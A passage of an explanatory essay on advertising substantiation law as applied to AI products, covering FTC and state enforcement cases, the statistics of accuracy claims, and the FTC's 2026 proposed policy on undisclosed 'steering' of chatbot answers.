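British advertisers have a similar duty under rule 3.7 of the CAP Code. Before submitting an ad for publication, they must hold documentary evidence for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that can be proved. If the evidence is inadequate, the ASA may treat the claim as misleading. WiggyDog lost the robot dog case partly because it sent the ASA nothing about the toy. The code imposes the duty directly, so the ASA doesn't need the weakest step in the American argument, which is an assumption about what consumers infer. Because the evidence must be documentary, an engineer's confidence in the product isn't enough.

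Australia has no general duty to hold evidence before making a claim. Its consumer law prohibits misleading claims, and since 2010 the ACCC has been able to send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to hand over information or documents that could support a claim. A company that ignores the notice or answers it falsely can face a penalty, but the rope company would not have broken Australian law merely by lacking evidence. The notices help the ACCC quickly find out which claims deserve a full investigation.

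Australian law is stricter about predictions. A company that makes a claim about the future must have reasonable grounds for it, and if the company offers no evidence of those grounds in court, the law treats the claim as misleading. This rule could apply to an AI company that sells a product by promising features it hasn't built yet.

### What the American programme achieved

The FTC began demanding evidence from major advertisers in the summer of 1971, a year before *Pfizer*. It often did so in "rounds", in which it publicised the inquiry and sent much the same demand to many companies in one industry, or to companies in different industries that made the same type of claim.

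The FTC abandoned the rounds in its 1984 statement. They had been costly for the companies and the agency, and had produced "little or no law enforcement benefit" compared with investigating companies one at a time. The FTC also thought the public had little to contribute to an inquiry into what evidence a company held. It now sends private requests to individual companies and rarely discloses an investigation before the investigation ends.

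However, the FTC judged the rounds by their value for law enforcement. A company that expects a public demand for proof may drop a weak claim before anyone asks about it, and that benefit would not appear in a count of cases.

Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, looked for wider effects of this sort in changes to how heavily companies advertised, which media they used, the wealth of media businesses and the success of new entrants. If people trust advertising more, it becomes a better investment, and new companies should gain in particular because they have no reputation to rely on. Sauer and Leffler concluded that the substantiation requirements had made advertising more credible.

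This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since this kind of market data can't show whether the ads became more accurate. The programme also combined a new legal standard with more vigorous enforcement, so the finding can't separate their effects. A regulator that copied the standard without the enforcement might see much less benefit.

### Does strict proof silence true claims?

Beales and colleagues object that if the law requires too much evidence, companies will withhold true and useful claims that they can't afford to prove. They still support requiring substantiation, and two of them, Muris and Pitofsky, had chaired the FTC. Pitofsky had also run its consumer protection bureau in the early 1970s. They favor the flexible test in *Pfizer* but argue that the FTC was replacing it with standards like those for new drugs. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation*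 (2011) had described the same shift in settlements that required two placebo-controlled studies for certain health claims about food. Abbott (2014), in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted the FTC to stop requiring clinical studies except in cases of outright fraud. Otherwise, Abbott warned, companies would compete on image and packaging instead of quality.

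The main evidence for the objection concerns breakfast cereal. In October 1984, Kellogg began citing the National Cancer Institute's statements that a high-fibre diet might reduce the risk of some cancers in its advertisements for All-Bran. Kellogg had no clinical trials, and it put the claim on its boxes even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food labels, banned health claims. According to Abbott, the FDA threatened to seize the cereal as an unapproved drug, but backed down when the FTC and the National Cancer Institute defended Kellogg. Other cereal makers soon made health claims too.

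*Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling*, a study by two FTC economists (Ippolito and Mathios, 1989), compared the market before and after the campaign. Between 1978 and 1984, when the public heard about fibre mainly from the government and the press, shoppers did not shift towards high-fibre cereals. From 1985 to 1987, the average fibre content of the cereal people bought rose by 7%, and the economists estimated that advertising led about two million more households to eat high-fibre cereals. In surveys of women, the share of smokers eating these cereals rose from 3.2% to 5.4% in a year, while the share of non-smokers hardly changed. The ads therefore seem to have reached people that public health campaigns had missed.

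People's knowledge changed more than their diets did. Mathios and Ippolito report in *Health Claims in Food Advertising and Labeling* that, among people who had not finished high school, the share who knew of a link between fibre and cancer rose from about 1% in 1984 to 18% in 1986.

A comparison of this kind can't rule out other causes. Mathios and Ippolito acknowledge this about the broader improvements in American diets after 1985, because government campaigns continued throughout. The cereal result is more persuasive because the change came soon after the ads began, and because companies had already been free to print fibre content on their boxes. They could now also tell people why fibre might matter.

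Kellogg's claim is still uncertain. In 2011 the World Cancer Research Fund upgraded the evidence that fibre protects against colorectal cancer from "probable" to "convincing", according to *Dietary fiber and the glycemic index*. Its analysis found a 10% lower risk for each additional 10 grams a day, but it relied on studies that followed people without controlling what they ate. *Anticancer potential of dietary fiber for colorectal carcinoma* describes a randomised trial of 398 people with a history of the disease, in which wheat bran made no significant difference to new tumours over three years. That trial covered only people at high risk, and both they and the researchers knew who was taking the bran. Even so, an unqualified claim that bran prevents cancer would probably have difficulty meeting the standard in *POM Wonderful*.

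The cereal case is better evidence against banning health claims than against requiring proof. The FDA's ban had kept cereal makers from making such claims, and the FTC defended Kellogg while its own substantiation rule was in force. The case doesn't show whether a company should need one trial or two. The court in *POM Wonderful* accepted part of the objection when it struck down the requirement for a second trial.

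Supporters of strict proof can also answer that a company with incomplete evidence is free to make a qualified claim. That answer depends on consumers understanding the qualification. The FTC's *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising* found no sign that disclosures and warnings stopped people from taking in truthful information about nutrients, but it was not designed to settle the question.

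In *Charting the Course*, Vladeck (2015) argues that the FTC should keep writing specific standards of proof into its orders on health claims. Vladeck ran the agency's consumer protection bureau when it brought the POM case, and regards the loss of the requirement for a second clinical trial as a "modest exception" to a victory. The strictest requirements appear in orders against particular companies, so other companies are formally free to use the flexible test. But Abbott suspects that the FTC also intends these orders as a signal to other companies, and a cautious lawyer would probably read them that way.

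The objection is strongest where a false claim would do little harm and proof would take years, as with cereal. Many claims about AI are much quicker to test. A company can try a chatbot on thousands of questions in a day, so it has little excuse for advertising the chatbot's accuracy without having measured it. But a claim that an AI tutor raises children's exam results is about people as well as software, so testing it could take as long as testing a health claim about pomegranate juice.

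## What evidence supports a claim about an AI system's performance

The FTC has accused several companies of advertising an AI product's accuracy based on the wrong test or no test, although software is quick to test. In September 2024 it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised buyers easy income from online shops, one concerned Rytr, a writing tool that generated customer reviews, and one concerned DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer". Cases about a weapons scanner and facial recognition software followed within months, and Fleischaker counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities.

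The companies in the FTC's accuracy cases settled, so no court has ruled on their evidence. The complaints are allegations that show what the FTC regards as inadequate proof, but a judge might be more lenient.

### Test results from the wrong material

Workado, an Arizona company then called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said it had trained the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

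According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's tool used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from their tests on academic text. It sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, but had not tested the model on that kind of text.

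The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing and published the results. At best, it classified 74.5% of those texts correctly. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

In a press release, the FTC described the second figure, 53%, as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint the figure covers only AI-written text. A detector that misses nearly half of AI-written text can still be right about most human writing. If half of the students' texts were human-written, and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written ones.

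Workado agreed to have evidence for any claim it advertises about how well its detectors work, to email its subscribers about the settlement and to file compliance reports. The order did not require it to pay anything.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that lets people open a home security panel with their face. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias", training on "millions of faces", and anti-spoofing technology that "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

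IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms several times for independent testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that compares facial recognition systems. The results contradicted the company's ads, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. In December 2023 its algorithms were not among NIST's 100 best at matching two images of the same person, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The "millions of faces" in the ads were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants the company had generated from them. IntelliVision had tested its anti-spoofing technology, but not enough to support a word like "ensures".

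The bias claim raised a harder question, because people disagree about what makes software biased. One possible definition requires equal error rates for every group, and others could include the developers' intentions or diligence. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, did not want the case to settle the definition. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, reasoned that IntelliVision could have specified a definition and didn't, so it needed evidence for every reasonable one. The same reasoning would apply to "accurate", "safe" or "reliable" in an ad for a chatbot.

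The order, which became final in January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its facial recognition is.

### Tests that depended on the seller or the settings

Evolv sold walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In its complaint, quoted by Inside Global Tech, the FTC called the term "weapons detection" "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners only detect metal.

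Evolv's best evidence was a report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it called "a trusted, fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment behind the report, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reports that the company released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page one. The longer version became public only because somebody mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a technology firm that had made a public records request.

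In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. A scanner can always catch more weapons if its owner accepts more false alarms. So a brochure could print a detection rate from one setting and a false alarm rate from another, and both could be correct even if no single setting achieves both.

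The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results. It also let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. This option excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen Evolv's scanners at work.

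NAD also looked at test conditions in its December 2025 decision on the "AI-Powered" Tiny Traveler baby monitor. According to the law firm Katten, the seller supported the label with documents about the AI chip and inspection reports confirming that the technology worked. Those documents couldn't show how well the monitor detected a crying baby. The feature worked only at certain distances and when the baby was in the frame, so the 78% accuracy that the company measured in its tests doesn't apply to a baby who has rolled out of view. NAD recommended that the ads disclose those limits clearly.

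### Opinions in place of tests

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment and said its service could apply the law to a customer's own situation. In *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC alleged that employees had never checked the quality of most of the legal features, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. An assault victim who wanted to sue could describe the assault to the chatbot only in a short phrase, and received a half-page letter.

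DoNotPay's website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the robot's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own articles.

According to the FTC, the company paid $193,000, had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The order doesn't prescribe a test. In a convincing one, the chatbot and practising lawyers might write letters for the same disputes, and other lawyers might grade the letters without knowing who wrote them.

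A more common version of this fault is to present users' impressions as measurements. Fleischaker lists it among the recurring problems in NAD's AI cases, where companies had based productivity claims on what users felt. A survey in which 70% of customers say an AI assistant saves them time measures their opinions. They may remember how fast the first draft appeared and forget the half hour they spent correcting it. Customers who gave up on the product probably didn't answer the survey. The company can still report the result as customers' opinion, but if the ad's net impression is that people finish their work faster, it needs evidence from timing people with and without the assistant.

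### One hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Such software sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces false or misleading statements. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 (also 0.001%) for "severe" ones.

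The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces denied the allegation and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The dispute is hard to judge from the figures alone, because one in 100,000 could refer to summaries, sentences or single facts, and somebody has to decide which errors are severe.

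The settlement, announced in September 2024, addresses that problem by requiring Pieces, for five years, to disclose what any advertised figure about its AI's output means and how it calculated the figure. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty, and it told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end the agreement after one year.

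### What the FTC asks a company to hold

The FTC's orders against Evolv, DoNotPay and Workado all require "competent and reliable evidence". The Evolv and Workado orders define this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must also consider all the relevant evidence, so it cannot rely on one favourable test out of five and ignore the rest.

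Workado's final order, also titled *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, is the most specific about AI. The company must keep:

- its testing protocols and its reasons for choosing particular measures
- the test data, with a record of where it came from and what kinds of text it contains
- its reasons for thinking that the data suits the way customers will use the product
- a record of any steps it took to keep training data out of the test
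- its statistical analysis, including counts of each type of error

It must also keep any evidence that casts doubt on its claims, including customer complaints. Other companies don't have to follow this list, but one that could produce everything on it would be in a strong position if the FTC asked for proof.

Outsiders may never see these records. The FTC's analysis of the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order contains no such duty. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, both advocacy groups, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that independent tests could count as evidence but that the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection. It had given a similar answer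 in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025) to a request for audits throughout the product's life.

Texas's approach gives customers more information. A hospital that knows how Pieces counted hallucinations can decide whether the count is relevant to its own patients, without waiting for a regulator to ask.

### How many tests a 98% claim needs

Suppose a company claims that the AI-text detector it sells is 98% accurate. To check this, an auditor collects 400 texts that are representative of what customers submit, knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The detector classifies 212 of them correctly, which is 53%.

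A different sample of 400 texts would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of texts. With p = 0.53 and n = 400, the margin is about 0.049, or 5 percentage points, so the detector's real accuracy on such texts is probably between 48% and 58%. A detector that was right 98% of the time would have classified about 392 correctly. The claim is false by a wide margin, and the auditor doesn't need to test further.

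To say with 95% confidence that its detector is at least 98% accurate, the company needs to test it on at least 149 texts, even if it gets every one right. If the detector's true accuracy were only 98%, its chance of getting n texts right in a row would be 0.98 to the power of n. That chance is 36% for 50 texts and 13% for 100, so a perfect score on either could easily be luck. It first falls below 5% at 149 texts. If the detector makes one mistake, the company needs 236 texts in total.

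These are minimums. A detector that is really 99% accurate would get 149 in a row right only about 22% of the time, so a company with a good product should plan a larger test.

By the same arithmetic, Pieces would need a much larger sample. To support a rate below one in 100,000, it would need to check nearly 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check, but at two minutes each, a clinician would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000.

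### Why 98% accuracy can still mean many false accusations

Even a well-supported figure can mislead people about what will happen when they use the product. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, through a detector that is right 98% of the time on both human and AI writing.

| | Detector flags as AI | Detector passes as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the essay | 98 | 2 | 100 |
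| A student wrote the essay | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The detector correctly flags 98 essays and wrongly flags 18 that students wrote themselves. So about 16% of its flags are wrong, though a teacher who has read "98% accurate" may well expect 2%. If AI had written only 10 of the essays, about 20 of the 30 flags would be wrong.

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how many students cheat, which the seller can't know. But the seller can publish separate accuracy figures for human and AI writing, and a university could then work out its own version of this table. A single accuracy figure can make a useless product look good, since a program that labeled all of these essays human would be 90% accurate.

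### Familiar questions and favourable setups

Developers often measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They also train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the benchmark. If it does, the model can reproduce answers it has already seen, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new questions.

A company that buys its model from someone else may not know what was in the training data, but it can write new questions after the training ended and keep them private. If the model does much worse on those than on public questions of equal difficulty, the public score is poor evidence. A test that doesn't overlap with the training data can still be irrelevant. The Norwegian students had kept their training data out of their tests, so the academic results may have been sound, but they applied only to research abstracts.

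A score also depends on the instructions the tester gives the model, the tools it can use, the time it has to work on an answer, and the number of attempts it gets. A model that answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in five independent attempts 99% of the time. A company could report the 99%, even though a customer who asks once has a 60% chance of getting a correct answer. The fair figure for an ad comes from the setup that customers get by default. If a company wants to advertise a score from a better setup, it should describe that setup next to the number, since a footnote would probably help as little as the one on Apple's web page.

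### When a claim needs fresh proof

A rope maker can rely on last year's test as long as it makes the rope the same way. A test of an AI product can go out of date overnight, because the company can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, price or advertisement. Sometimes another company makes the change. DoNotPay's service relied partly on a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, so an update at OpenAI could have altered DoNotPay's letters.

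Evidence can also go out of date while the product stays the same. A detector trained on ChatGPT's writing may fail on text from a newer model with a different style, so its accuracy can drop each time such a model comes out.

The FTC has begun to consider how current a company's evidence is. Its order against Evolv requires the company to have evidence of sufficient quality and quantity when it makes a claim. The Workado order adds "timeliness" and requires the company to have the evidence when it first makes a claim and "each time" it repeats it. Leaving a claim on a web page arguably repeats it every day. The order binds only Workado, but other companies also need a reasonable basis for their claims, and a test of a model that customers no longer use is weak grounds for a claim about the one they have.

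A sensible rule would require new evidence when a change could plausibly make the advertised claim false, rather than after every small change. Replacing or retraining the model would normally call for retesting, and so would a change to its standing instructions, tools or sensitivity settings that affects the advertised task. A company should also retest when its customers start using the product for something new, or when the material the product handles changes, as happens with a detector. If a supplier can alter the model without notice, the company needs to test on a schedule.

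How often a company should retest depends partly on how far its measured result exceeds the advertised figure. A company that measures 99.5% and advertises "over 95%" can tolerate a small decline, while one that measures 98.3% and advertises 98% can't. A quick check of 400 texts after each update would catch a fall from 98% to 90% but could easily miss a fall to 97%, because a result near 98% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The company would need a larger test before it could keep advertising 98%.

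Compulsory retesting need not delay the updates that companies often make to fix faults in their models, though companies may object that it would. The duty applies to the advertisement, so a company can release an update at once and take down the percentage until it has new results.

Claims that take a long time to test are harder to support. A trial of whether an AI tutor raises exam results might last a school year, and the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive. It could still advertise the result, with the date and a statement that the trial tested the earlier version, if quicker tests give it good reason to think the new version teaches at least as well.

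## When a chatbot's false answer is deception and when it is error

A test can show how often a chatbot is wrong, but not whether its maker has deceived anyone. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. The model may have made a random error. The company may have known that its chatbot often makes this kind of error but advertised that it rarely does. Or the company may have trained the chatbot to play down side effects because a drug maker pays the company to, which few users would suspect. If the chatbot also said it was a pharmacist, it made another false statement, about itself.

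A chatbot's false answer poses the same danger to the user whether it is deception or error, and American deception law doesn't require intent. The legal outcome depends mostly on what the company has represented to its users and whether the false answer counts as the company's own representation.

### Random errors and understated error rates

The deception test, taken literally, covers random errors. The answer about the medicines is false, a reasonable person could believe it, and it concerns health, and the FTC presumes that health claims are material. On that reading, any company with a popular chatbot would break the law many times a day.

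A narrower reading is more plausible. A calculator that shows a wrong sum is faulty, but its maker deceives buyers only if it has given them a false idea of how reliable the calculator is. Likewise, the answer about the medicines is part of the chatbot's performance, and the company's representation is whatever the company has stated or implied about that performance.

This reading works less well when a company uses a chatbot to describe its own goods. If an airline's chatbot misstates the airline's refund rules, customers will reasonably take the answer as the airline's, as they would if it came from a call-centre worker. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan writes that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of a company's autonomous agents.

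An understated error rate is simpler to judge, because the company makes that claim itself and nobody has to decide who is responsible for a particular answer. Pieces Technologies' dispute with Texas over its hallucination rate was of this kind. Vague claims can mislead too. If a company advertises that mistakes are "rare" and its own tests show that 3% of answers are wrong, a user who asks 50 questions has about a 78% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent. A 3% error rate might fairly be called rare in a film quiz, but not in advice about medicines.

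Saying nothing about errors is harder to judge. A company that sells a general chatbot without publishing an error rate probably isn't deceiving buyers, at least while most people know that chatbots make mistakes. But if it sold the same model as a medication checker, it would mislead buyers by not disclosing a high error rate.

### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses hidden aims. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it for comment on July 1. President Trump had ordered the statement in a December 2025 executive order directed at state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order gave the FTC 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), but the agency took more than six months.

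Comments closed on July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would only explain to companies how the FTC intends to apply Section 5, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

The FTC's argument starts with advertising from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" and Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It also relies on companies selling their products as tools for solving problems and providing information, as Inside Privacy notes. From this the FTC infers a promise that AI systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

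That is a promise about what the company is aiming for, which explains how the FTC can leave ordinary errors alone. A company that builds a chatbot to answer accurately has kept its promise even if the technology isn't good enough to succeed. Hallucinations caused by technological limits therefore raise no concern by themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). But a company could deceive people by understating how often its system makes mistakes, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out.

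A company breaks the inferred promise by **steering**, the FTC's word for designing an AI system to pursue aims other than those its users set or reasonably expect. The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists other possible motives, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences. The motive does not affect liability. The FTC exempts some departures from users' requests, such as blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks.

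Steering is not deceptive if users know about it. The FTC says a company's disclosure would have to "make clear" that the company is prioritising aims users didn't request and wouldn't expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later marketing contradicts. The further a system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. A company that openly sells a chatbot with a religious outlook could presumably rely on the product's name and description, while a general assistant with the same outlook would need a notice that users keep seeing.

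### How often users check the answers

To show how much users depend on AI, the FTC cites a figure that over 90% of them don't fact-check its answers. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, identifies the source in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* as a March 2026 *Forbes* column. The column's headline puts the figure at 91% and attributes it to Anthropic.

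The column was probably describing the AI Fluency Index, a study of how people work with Claude that Anthropic (2026) published in February. Anthropic used an AI model to search 9,830 conversations from one week in January for 11 kinds of behaviour, including fact-checking, rather than asking users whether they check facts. The 91% is presumably the share of conversations in which the model found no fact-checking.

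If so, the FTC's figure describes conversations rather than people, and covers only what users typed. Anthropic warns that users may compare an answer with their own knowledge without mentioning it, or test the work somewhere else. A user who read the answer about the two medicines and then phoned a pharmacist would be counted as not having checked. Such outside checks may be common. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they check Claude's work, they usually described verifying it against something external.

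There is better evidence that people accept wrong answers from an experiment whose 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. But Sayyed points out that relying on a chatbot is different from believing something about how its maker trained it. Users may rely on an answer and still expect the company to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

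The proposal's example about "historical injustices" also rests on only one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed argues that an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should hold its own policy to a similar standard. Before it finishes the statement, the FTC could survey users about what they expect or order companies to hand over information about how they train their models.

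### Whether the companies made this promise

The theory is easiest to defend in cases that don't involve politics. In the example of the chatbot that plays down side effects for a drug maker, users would certainly want to know about the payments, and they could not discover them from its answers. The FTC already objects when an influencer hides a payment from a brand, and according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the proposal follows the same logic. Sayyed criticises much of the statement but agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if its maker designed it for aims materially different from the ones they expect.

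Critics object to how the FTC infers a legal promise from slogans. Sayyed considers "Meet your thinking partner", another slogan the FTC quotes, to be puffery. To show that people take a specific promise from those words, the FTC would normally need outside evidence, such as a copy test. It has none, and it infers from several companies' advertising that the whole industry makes the same promise.

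xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic includes safety among Claude's selling points. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), three digital-rights groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF) argue that people who choose between such products already have reason to know that developers shape answers in different ways. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's unpopular 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, and adds that the agency has not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer.

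The objection doesn't excuse the company that took secret payments from a drug maker, since hardly anyone would expect a "thinking partner" to be paid that way. It is stronger on contested political subjects, where officials can only guess what users expect. Sayyed would examine each company's own advertising and require evidence of how people understood it. This would be slower than a general rule for the industry, but it is how the FTC usually proves an implied claim that isn't obvious.

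### What "accurate" means for a chatbot

The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that consumers often expect this. It offers no test for deciding which undisclosed aims are deceptive, and it admits in a footnote that the exact line around bias may be hard to draw. It also doesn't define "ideological objectives" or "best output". A developer that trains its chatbot to discuss suicide cautiously, for example, can't be sure whether the FTC would consider this a safety measure or deceptive steering.

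Sayyed thinks the FTC is selective about what it treats as deception. A chatbot that refuses a request for safety reasons also departs from what the user wanted, but the FTC exempts some refusals without asking whether users expect them. The FTC's examples of wrongdoing concern "equity", historical injustices and left-wing ideology. Sayyed would have the FTC apply one rule to every undisclosed aim, and act only if it has evidence that users expected something else and would care about the difference.

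Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF doubt that accuracy is a usable standard for chatbots. Accuracy works for software that labels medical scans, because somebody can compare each label with the patient's diagnosis. A language model is first trained to reproduce the statistical patterns of words in its training text, so it is technically accurate if it matches those patterns, whether or not the text was true. Developers then have to train it further, partly on people's judgements about which answers are better, before it is useful as an assistant. A regulator therefore has no original, undistorted chatbot to use for comparison.

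The argument is right that no chatbot is neutral, but many questions still have right answers. A company that trains its chatbot to give wrong answers about a drug's side effects has distorted it by any sensible standard. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to what an investigator can verify, such as whether the system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified. The policy would then not cover advice about a marriage or the slant of a persuasive essay.

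To prove that a company steered its chatbot toward false answers, the FTC can demand the company's training instructions and internal messages. These would be better evidence than the answers alone, because a list of false answers about a drug looks much the same whether the company intended them or not.

### Free speech

The First Amendment severely limits the US government's power to control what people and companies say, although it does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the FTC's policy applied to newspapers, which also tell readers that they aim to report the truth. An agency could then decide that a paper had put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy, and make it either change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. American courts would almost certainly strike that down.

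The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display. They argue that a developer makes similar choices when it trains a chatbot. The Court has not decided whether the protection covers those choices, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement. That reply is strong when a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertises that it never adjusts answers for political reasons but does, the FTC can sue over the advertisement without deciding whether any answer was right.

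The reply is weaker when the FTC has inferred the promise from a slogan, because the company can't withdraw a promise it never expressly made. It has to change its chatbot's answers or publish a notice that satisfies the agency. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, accuses the FTC of abandoning its earlier focus on capability claims to police the truth of what AI systems generate.

The proposal's political origins add to the difficulty, because courts are especially hostile to rules that single out one viewpoint. According to Public Knowledge and the other two groups, the order that required the statement builds on an earlier order on federal AI purchases, which listed "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" among objectionable ideas. The groups say they would object just as much if a future commission used the same power against chatbot answers about climate science or vaccines.

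Even the disclosure that would avoid liability raises a free-speech problem. The government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A notice that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and the company may sincerely disagree with it. The three groups suggest that a law could instead require companies to publish their training sources or the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before a conversation begins. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

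A published system prompt would show an instruction to favour a sponsor's medicine, so nobody would have to characterise the company's motives. The FTC would still need its investigative powers to find the same preference if the company had instilled it through training, because the prompt would not show it.

### Colorado's discrimination law

The FTC's main example of a state law that encourages steering is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by automated systems. The FTC objects that the law pushes developers to avoid answers that could cause a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one protected group than for others, even if unintended.

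PPC Land reports that xAI challenged the original version of Colorado's law in April 2026, that the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and that a federal court halted enforcement. The legislature passed a replacement in May that takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC still thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns" because it could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product.

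Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their likely performance, and finds that it ranks women lower on average. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, the company adjusts the scores. In the FTC's view, the company is deceiving employers if it keeps advertising the most accurate predictions possible without mentioning the adjustment, and it can't use the Colorado law as a defence. This view is fairly conventional if the adjustment makes the predictions worse, but it might make them better, for instance if the software had learned from old performance reviews that underrated women.

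The FTC goes further and argues that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. The FTC Act does not expressly pre-empt such laws, so the agency calls the pre-emption implied. Sayyed points out that this argument is flawed because, under the FTC's own account of disclosure, the company can obey both laws by adjusting the scores and telling employers that it has done so.

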